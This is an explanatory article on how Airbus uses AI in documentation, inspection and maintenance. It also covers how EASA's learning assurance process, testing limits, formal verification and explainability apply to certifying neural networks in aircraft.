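| Drafts with an error | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that the reviewer catches | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 2 | 10 |

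The AI makes fewer than half as many errors, but twice as many get through if reviewers become less careful. In this example, the change improves safety only if reviewers still catch more than 75% of the errors. A reviewer who checks 10 drafts a day would find one with an error about once a week, and automation bias makes it tempting to skim the others. Reviewers may also have more to check, because a team that can produce drafts faster will probably produce more of them. Weimer says that AI supports people and "humans take the decision", but humans take the decision in all three columns, including the one where more errors get through.

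Managers can measure how well reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to some drafts. Suppose they add 25, and the reviewers find 20 of them along with 12 real errors. The reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors, so the drafts probably contained about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real ones, of which 3 were missed. This method underestimates the number of missed errors if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, so the planted errors should include missing steps as well as wrong numbers. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the documents go out.

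### Inspection images

Airbus has published much less about AI for inspection. Weimer lists visual inspection and cameras on the factory floor among Airbus's uses of AI, but does not describe what the inspector sees. In 2021, Redon gave solar panel inspection as an example.

In a typical system, the software marks suspect areas on a photograph or scan, and the inspector decides whether each is a defect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a crack, and the software marks 9 of these along with 40 images of sound parts. An inspector who looks only at the 49 marked images saves about 95% of the work but will miss the tenth crack. The inspector has verified every mark but relied completely on the software for the other 951 images. Under EASA's principle, the software would then need qualification if the inspection matters for safety.

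The inspector could avoid this by examining all 1,000 images first and looking at the software's marks afterwards. If the inspector, like the software, misses one crack in ten, and for unrelated reasons, only one crack in a hundred would get past both. Working in this order makes the inspection safer but saves no time, so a manufacturer that buys the software to save time will want to qualify it.

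### Skywise alerts

Skywise is Airbus's data platform for airlines and, since April 2026, also the name of the subsidiary that runs it. It has about 140 customers, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Airbus Services* (2026). One of its products, Skywise Fleet Performance+, predicts failures from sensor readings and maintenance records. Airbus's partners, including the equipment makers Liebherr and Collins Aerospace, contribute algorithms for the components they know best.

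For more than twenty years, maintenance teams have had software that groups related alerts. With Airbus's older program, Airman, staff could watch warnings arrive during a flight and open the technical documents for them (Airbus, 2022). Fleet Performance+ also predicts faults before the aircraft triggers any alert. It analyses the text of past records to find repeated faults, the most probable cause and the relevant documents. Airbus (2023) lists the program's users as maintenance control staff, reliability engineers and fleet managers.

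Airbus' *Predictability of your operations* describes these functions but gives no confidence figures or false-alert rates. The "most probable cause" can have a probability of 90%, or of 30% if every other cause is less likely. An engineer might order the part in the first case but run more tests in the second. The product ranks technical issues by operational and economic impact, according to Airbus (2024), so a low-ranked issue isn't necessarily less important for safety.

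The published results come from satisfied users. Airbus (2024) reports that EasyJet avoided 44 cancellations in July 2024 and 35 in August, and that a typical A320 has more than 180 monitored items. *Korean Air renforce ses capacités de maintenance avec Airbus* (Dagouret, 2025) reports that Korean Air credits its data-based maintenance with avoiding more than 100 possible disruptions in 2024. The numbers of avoided cancellations and disruptions are estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and some of the parts might have lasted until the next planned check.

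Workshops can provide better evidence by testing the parts that airlines remove. If a workshop finds nothing wrong, the industry calls the result "No Fault Found". These cases cost money, and replacing a healthy part gives a mechanic a chance to make a mistake. Airbus expects Liebherr's knowledge of its own equipment to reduce them. Airlines would learn more about the alerts from the share of removed parts that had a real fault than from the number of cancellations avoided.

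When Skywise issues an alert, a technician investigates it and does any necessary work under the approved instructions, and certifying staff sign the aircraft's release to service. A missed failure is usually tolerable because the airline still does its scheduled inspections and the aircraft still has its own warnings. But if an airline skipped an inspection because Skywise predicted no fault, it would be relying on the model without anyone checking the component.

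### The Mistral AI agreement

Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral AI on 28 May 2026. Airbus will get licences for all of Mistral's products, which it can run on its own computers, and some influence over what Mistral develops next (Airbus, 2026). Running the models in-house matters for confidential designs and military work, but it doesn't make the models' answers more accurate.

The planned uses need different checks:

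- **Documentation:** The models would automate parts of writing technical documents for airliners and helicopters. Reviewers would have to check the drafts for missing steps as well as wrong ones.
- **Engineering:** AI-driven simulations would help to optimise aircraft parts. Engineers would need error estimates that hold for the designs the optimiser selects.
- **Certification support:** Engineers could get help during development, testing and certification. The verification engineer would still have to check the evidence independently.
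- **Pilot assistance:** Airbus's Pooja Narayan expects advances in flight as well as in maintenance documents, according to Dubois, in *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*.

Airbus said in May that work had begun in some areas but did not identify them. The assistants in Weimer's slides predate the agreement, so they aren't evidence of its progress. In July, Airbus chose the French cloud company Scaleway to host sensitive applications. It plans to move about 70 critical ones by the end of 2028, according to CNA's *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push*. In November, Airbus extended its work with Mistral to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026).

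CNA also reports that Airbus plans to use Mistral's technology in certified aviation systems. A crew has far less time than an engineer to check a doubtful answer, so Airbus would have to produce much more of the evidence before such a system entered service.

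## How a learned component is certified

To certify a neural network, an aircraft maker must show that training produced a network that does its job, and that the aircraft's computer runs it correctly. Conventional software assurance gives good evidence about the computer but very little about the training. EASA developed learning assurance to supply the missing evidence about training. Airbus has published a worked example of much of the process, for a helicopter function still at the research stage.

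### What DO-178C can't show

Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so operators rely on a deliberately pessimistic estimate. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates takeoff weight from 14 measurements, including speed, altitude and engine power. Airbus Helicopters developed it with the French research centre ONERA. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and predictions of when parts will wear out.

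If engineers had a formula for the weight, they could apply DO-178C as usual by writing the formula as a requirement, linking the code to it and testing the code on inputs with known answers. Without a formula, Valot and colleagues can limit the average error over many takeoffs, but they can't specify the right output for a particular set of inputs.

The network runs on simple code that multiplies, adds and keeps values within limits. Engineers can trace each of these operations to a requirement, but the same code would run with any set of learned parameters. If bad training data made the network overestimate every helicopter's weight by 20%, the code could still pass every check on its arithmetic. Full code coverage wouldn't rule out this error either, because a single test can achieve it, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

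### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA's learning assurance process has two Vs side by side, which form a W. In the first V, engineers train a model and verify it on development computers. In the second, they turn the model into aircraft software and verify the software.

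| Step | What engineers do | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | Define the task, the accuracy and the operating conditions | Reviewed requirements, and a range for each operating condition |
| Data | Collect, label, clean and divide the data | The origin of the data, every change to it, and checks for gaps |
| Training | Choose a type of model and train it | The model's structure and settings, training curves, and evidence that the training is reproducible |
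| Model verification | Test the model on new data, with noise and in adverse conditions | Test results and a description of the final model |
| Implementation | Convert the model into aircraft software | A record of each conversion, and the usual DO-178C documents |
| Verification on the target hardware | Repeat the tests on the aircraft computer, then with the real sensors | A comparison with the trained model, and timing measurements |

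EASA sets objectives for each step but leaves the methods to the developer, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Two companies could therefore meet the same objective with evidence of very different quality, and EASA would have to judge both.

### Requirements and data

The weight estimator uses 25 readings of each measurement, taken twice a second. Its average error must be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight, and it must account for more than 80% of the variation in the true weights. Without the second requirement, a network that always gave the same typical weight might pass if most of the helicopters weighed about the same. Valot and colleagues assumed that a safety assessment had assigned the function level C.

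Engineers define the operational design domain (ODD) as a range for each of the 14 measurements. They can make a range narrower than the helicopter's own limits to exclude values where they have too little data or the model performs badly. A narrower range makes the requirements easier to meet, but the function is then unavailable for more of the flight. Outside the ODD, the software has to mark the estimate as invalid.

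EASA wants three separate sets of data. Engineers train the model on one, use another to choose between versions, and keep the third, the test set, for the final verification. If they change the model because of the test results, they may need a new test set, because a model adjusted until it passes could suit only those examples.

The test data also have to cover the ODD, but they can't include every combination of conditions. If engineers divide each of the 14 measurements into 10 intervals, there are 10¹⁴ combinations, even if the measurements don't change over time. When engineers evaluate performance, EASA asks them to cover every pair of ODD parameters. There are 14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91 pairs, each with 100 combinations of intervals, so the tests have to cover 9,100 combinations. A few thousand examples could do that, but they could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once,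 such as low sun, a wet runway and worn paint.

Engineers can also remove combinations that don't matter. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, did this for a collision-avoidance system. For example, they removed cases where two aircraft are far apart in height and only seconds from passing each other, because they can't collide. Removing such cases reduced the space they had to cover by about 60%. They count a combination as covered if it contains at least one example, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct behaviour there.

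EASA looked for better methods through the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), a two-year study by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA has published the final report, but Issue 02 drew on the project's earlier results, which were somewhat discouraging. Developers have to assess the completeness of data case by case, using several methods and a lot of expert judgement. One method compresses the data into a two- or three-dimensional plot, in which an empty area may indicate missing examples. This can reveal a gap that nobody had thought of, but the compression can also hide one. A plot that mostly reflects brightness and distance might look full even if the data contained no images of wet runways.

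### Training and the generalisation gap

A model usually makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data. The difference is the generalisation gap, and EASA asks applicants for a numerical limit on it. One classic limit, which EASA gives as an example, is

gap < √[ (d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N ],

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and d measures how flexible the type of model is. A more flexible model can fit more patterns, including accidental ones.

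If d is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, and engineers have a million training examples, the formula with δ at 5% gives a gap of up to 0.23. A network that was wrong on 1% of its training images could be wrong on 24% of new ones. To reduce the limit to one percentage point, engineers would need about 1.2 billion examples. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

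A separate test set gives a much tighter limit, because the model had no chance to fit it. For n independent test examples, a standard formula is

gap < √[ ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n ].

With a million test examples and the same δ, the error rate on new data is at most about 0.12 percentage points above the test error rate. This bound is far more useful, but it holds only if the new data come from the same conditions as the test data, so a million images from sunny airports give no guarantee for fog.

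### Verifying the trained model

In the test, the weight estimator had an average error of 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight and accounted for 84.9% of the variation. It therefore met both requirements. Valot and colleagues also wanted 99% confidence that the true average error was within 5% of the measured one. They calculated the number of test examples from

n > (2.576 × σ ÷ (0.05 × average error))²,

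where σ is the spread of the errors. Their answer is 1,811, and they had 2,110.

The published inputs don't obviously give that answer. Valot and colleagues set σ at 0.05 without giving a unit. If σ were a fraction of the maximum takeoff weight, like the average error of 0.019, the formula would require about 18,000 examples, so they probably measured it on a different scale. They also resampled the test results 10,000 times and estimated that the true average error is below 2%, which is consistent with the smaller number of examples.

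The average error can be low even when some errors are large. If 1% of the estimates were wrong by 10% and the rest by 1.8%, the average error would be about 1.9%. For a terrain warning, a limit on the largest errors might be more useful than one on the average.

EASA also asks whether small disturbances, such as sensor noise, change the output too much. The published stability test changes each input by only the smallest step the computer can represent and checks that the normalised output changes by less than 0.001. This shows that rounding is harmless, but engineers would need a separate test with realistic sensor noise.

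### From the trained model to the aircraft computer

The software used to train a model is too large and changes too often for an aircraft. Engineers therefore export a description of the model, which lists every operation and every learned parameter, and build the aircraft software from it. At Airbus Helicopters, a qualified tool generated the code for the network, and the engineers stored the parameters in a separate data file so that they can retrain the model without changing the code. When the computer starts, it calculates a checksum to detect corruption of the file.

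Valot and colleagues also replaced some of the network's operations, whose outputs had no upper limit and could have become too large for the computer to store. The new operations keep each value between 0 and 1. The engineers note that this change can reduce accuracy, in which case the network needs more training. Under EASA's process, a change that affects the model's behaviour belongs in the first V, so engineers must also verify the changed model.

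Next, the team compared the trained model with the aircraft version on two types of avionics processor. Eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format gave exactly the same outputs on the test set. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, which rounds the result differently. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference.

Exact agreement between the trained model and the aircraft version is convenient because the accuracy measured on the trained model also applies to the aircraft version, but it isn't always necessary. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) proposes allowing differences that fit within the unused part of the error limit. The weight estimator has an average error of 1.9% and a limit of 3%, so the aircraft version would still comply if none of its outputs differed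 from the trained model's by more than 1.1% of the maximum weight.

The network must also produce each estimate in less than a millisecond. The team measured its running time on both processors, but a certification project would have to establish the longest possible running time, including delays from other software using the same processor.

### How much testing can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, engineers need enough trials that a system with exactly that rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

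n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million.

If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4.7 million. The same calculation works approximately for failures per flight hour.

| Failure condition | Maximum rate per flight hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

The A330 and A340 fleets had flown 28 million hours when the ATSB investigated Qantas 72. Three billion hours is more than 100 times that. Simulators can run faster than real time and in parallel, but a simulator that draws glare incorrectly will repeat the error in every simulated hour. Real flights aren't fully independent either, especially if many use the same runway. A retrained model is a new model, so engineers can't simply add its hours to those of the old one.

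Testing can't prove these rates for ordinary software either, but engineers can also review that software's design. They can't review a network's parameters in the same way, so more of the case for certifying it depends on data and tests. This is a good reason for EASA's decision to keep learned models out of levels A and B at first. At level C, 300,000 hours of recorded or simulated flight is large but realistic.

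### Formal verification

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each part of a network can produce. If one part calculates 2x − 3y + 1, and x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, the result can range from −2 to 3. The software uses this range as the input to the next part and repeats the process until it reaches the network's output.

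Valot and colleagues used this method to prove that no permitted input can make a value in the weight estimator too large for its number format. Testing could not have covered every input. The proof does not show that the estimates are accurate, and it could also hold for a network that always gave the wrong weight.

The ranges also tend to become too wide in larger networks, because the method ignores connections between values. For example, if x is between 0 and 1 and a network subtracts x from itself, the result is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. More exact methods avoid this but can take far longer. Christensen and colleagues describe how a tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, using an amount of computation that grows exponentially with network size. They also cite a comparison in which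 no existing tool was both complete and able to handle large networks.

Images pose another problem because nobody can describe mathematically what every runway looks like. Engineers can prove that changing each pixel by up to 1% won't move the detected runway by more than two pixels, but each proof covers only the image they started with. EASA called formal methods promising for testing robustness but limited to such local checks.

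### Protection through architecture

Designers can use a network where they have proved that it behaves correctly and use conventional software elsewhere. In DLR's collision-avoidance safety net, a table corrects the network's errors, but only at points on a grid of inputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, an earlier version also covered the space between the points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used formal tools to check the network throughout each one. If the tools couldn't confirm a box, the system used the table there. For this approach, the developers had to fix both aircraft's speeds and consider only a single moment of the encounter.

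The weight estimator has a simpler protection, a software limit that keeps its output between the helicopter's empty weight, including crew, and its maximum takeoff weight. This rules out absurd estimates but not plausible wrong ones. It also prevents the system from ever reporting an overloaded helicopter, because the output cannot exceed the permitted maximum. To warn crews about overloading, Airbus would have to extend the range and collect data on overloaded takeoffs.

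For a landing aid, runtime monitors and comparisons with other sensors would have a similar role. They reduce the number of network errors that reach the crew, but certifiers need evidence about the monitors too.

### Development explainability

EASA asks applicants to identify who, apart from the end users, needs explanations of the model, what explanations they need, and which methods will provide them. These explanations are partly meant to help find unintended behaviour. Suppose a runway detector performs well in every test, but a heat map suggests that it relies on a row of hangars beside the runway. Engineers could cover the hangars in the test images and run the network again. If the detected runway moved, they would have found a fault that the original tests missed because the test images came from the same airports as the training data.

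The heat map alone would not have proved this. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) supports the use of explanations in certification but warns that they can give a false sense of understanding. It recommends testing whether an explanation corresponds to a real causal influence, as covering the hangars does.

### What to record for investigators

Objective EXP-09 concerns the data needed to explain, after a flight, how the system behaved and how the crew interacted with it. The table applies this objective to a camera-based landing aid.

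| Data to keep | What investigators could find out |
|---|---|
| Camera images and other sensor readings | What information the system had |
| The network's output and confidence | Whether the network made the error, or the software after it |
| Results of the monitors | Whether the system detected a problem |
| Software version and parameter file | Which model to run again |
| What the displays showed and which alerts sounded | What the crew could have known |
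| Crew inputs, such as selecting or disconnecting the system | How the crew responded, and when |

All of these need a common clock to establish the order of events. If an alert appeared two seconds before the crew disconnected the system, they probably responded to it, but if it appeared two seconds afterwards, they had noticed the problem themselves.

The amount of data varies enormously. The weight estimator uses 14 × 25 = 350 numbers per takeoff, or 1,400 bytes at four bytes each. It clears its memory before each estimate, so engineers can reproduce the result from those numbers and the correct version of the software. A three-megapixel black-and-white camera taking 30 images a second produces about 90 megabytes a second at one byte per pixel. The last 77 seconds of an approach would fill about 7 gigabytes, and 25 hours would fill about 8 terabytes.

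Compressing the video would help, but it changes the pixels, so the network might give a different output if investigators reran it. A sensible compromise would be to keep uncompressed images for the last few minutes of the flight and compressed ones for the rest, along with every output the network gave at the time.

The other purpose of the recordings is routine monitoring, in which engineers look for a gradual decline in accuracy. They need only a few numbers from each of thousands of flights, rather than the full detail of one flight that investigators need. Airbus could record the difference between the aircraft's position according to the camera and its position according to the instrument landing system on every approach that has both.

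### The joint standard

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for learned components, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its role would be similar to that of DO-178C, which both EASA and the FAA accept. The draft also uses the W-shaped process and connects it to the existing standards for systems, software and hardware.

Airbus has a large part in this work. Sandrine Serres of Airbus is one of the joint group's two chairs, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. Airbus was also a partner in DEEL, a research project based in Toulouse whose certification group published the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* in 2021. The white paper covered aircraft, trains and cars, and dealt with problems such as data quality, robustness and explainability. Bezzecchi and colleagues name it as one of the sources for the new standard.

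The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned publication for June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the document as under development. The standards group's page now describes it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The delay matters to EASA, which wants to use the standard for the rules that will follow NPA 2025-07.

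The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and only up to level C. It will leave out information security and human factors, so a company could follow the whole standard and still have no evidence that pilots can understand the system's output.

### What regulators have approved

| Learned function | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
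| Collins Aerospace's cruise altitude adviser | D | The FAA has agreed how Collins can show compliance |
| Traffic detection system | Not public | EASA thought it might certify the system in early 2026 |
| Airbus Helicopters' weight estimator | C, assumed | Research |
| Airbus's camera-based landing systems | Not public | Research |

The Collins adviser uses a small neural network, in place of a slower conventional calculation, to suggest an efficient altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins chose a function of low criticality so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. The agreement covers the method of compliance and does not approve a finished product. It sets only a limited precedent for a landing aid, because a pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion with little consequence, and engineers can compare the network with the calculation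 it replaces.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later mentioned the traffic detection system, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA does not appear to have announced that the system has been certified. The agencies have not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

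### Is explainability necessary if performance is proved?

Some standards writers would judge a learned model mainly by its results. The SAE and EUROCAE group called safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The FAA has asked applicants for evidence on six characteristics: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity and completeness of data. None of the six is an explanation of how the model works, although the FAA also expects people to be able to understand or oversee AI decisions. The published requirements for Airbus's weight estimator don't include explainability either.

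There is a reasonable case for this view. Regulators license pilots after tests and training, without knowing how their brains identify a runway. Passengers are also safer with an accurate system that nobody can explain than with a less accurate one that is easy to explain. A convincing but wrong explanation could lead a certifier to accept a model that needed more testing.

Examiners can infer less from a network's test results than from a pilot's, because they know a great deal about how people fail. Unlike a pilot who can land at ten airports, a network might mistake a row of hangars for an essential part of the runway. A performance test will reveal this mistake only if it includes a runway without hangars. EASA therefore treats development explainability, alongside the tests, as evidence that a model has no unintended behaviour.

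How much a separate explanation adds depends on the model. Engineers can vary the weight estimator's 14 measurements one at a time and see how the output changes, so they may learn little more from an explanation. They can't do this with the millions of pixels in a camera image, so a method that helps them choose what to test next is much more valuable there.

Performance figures are also of little use after an accident. Suppose a landing aid has a proven rate of one failure per 100,000 flight hours, and it guides an A350 off the side of a runway. The accident might be the rare failure that everyone had accepted, or the first sign of a fault that will recur on every wet runway at dusk. EASA would have to decide within days whether other aircraft could keep using the system, and for that it would need to know why the network was wrong.
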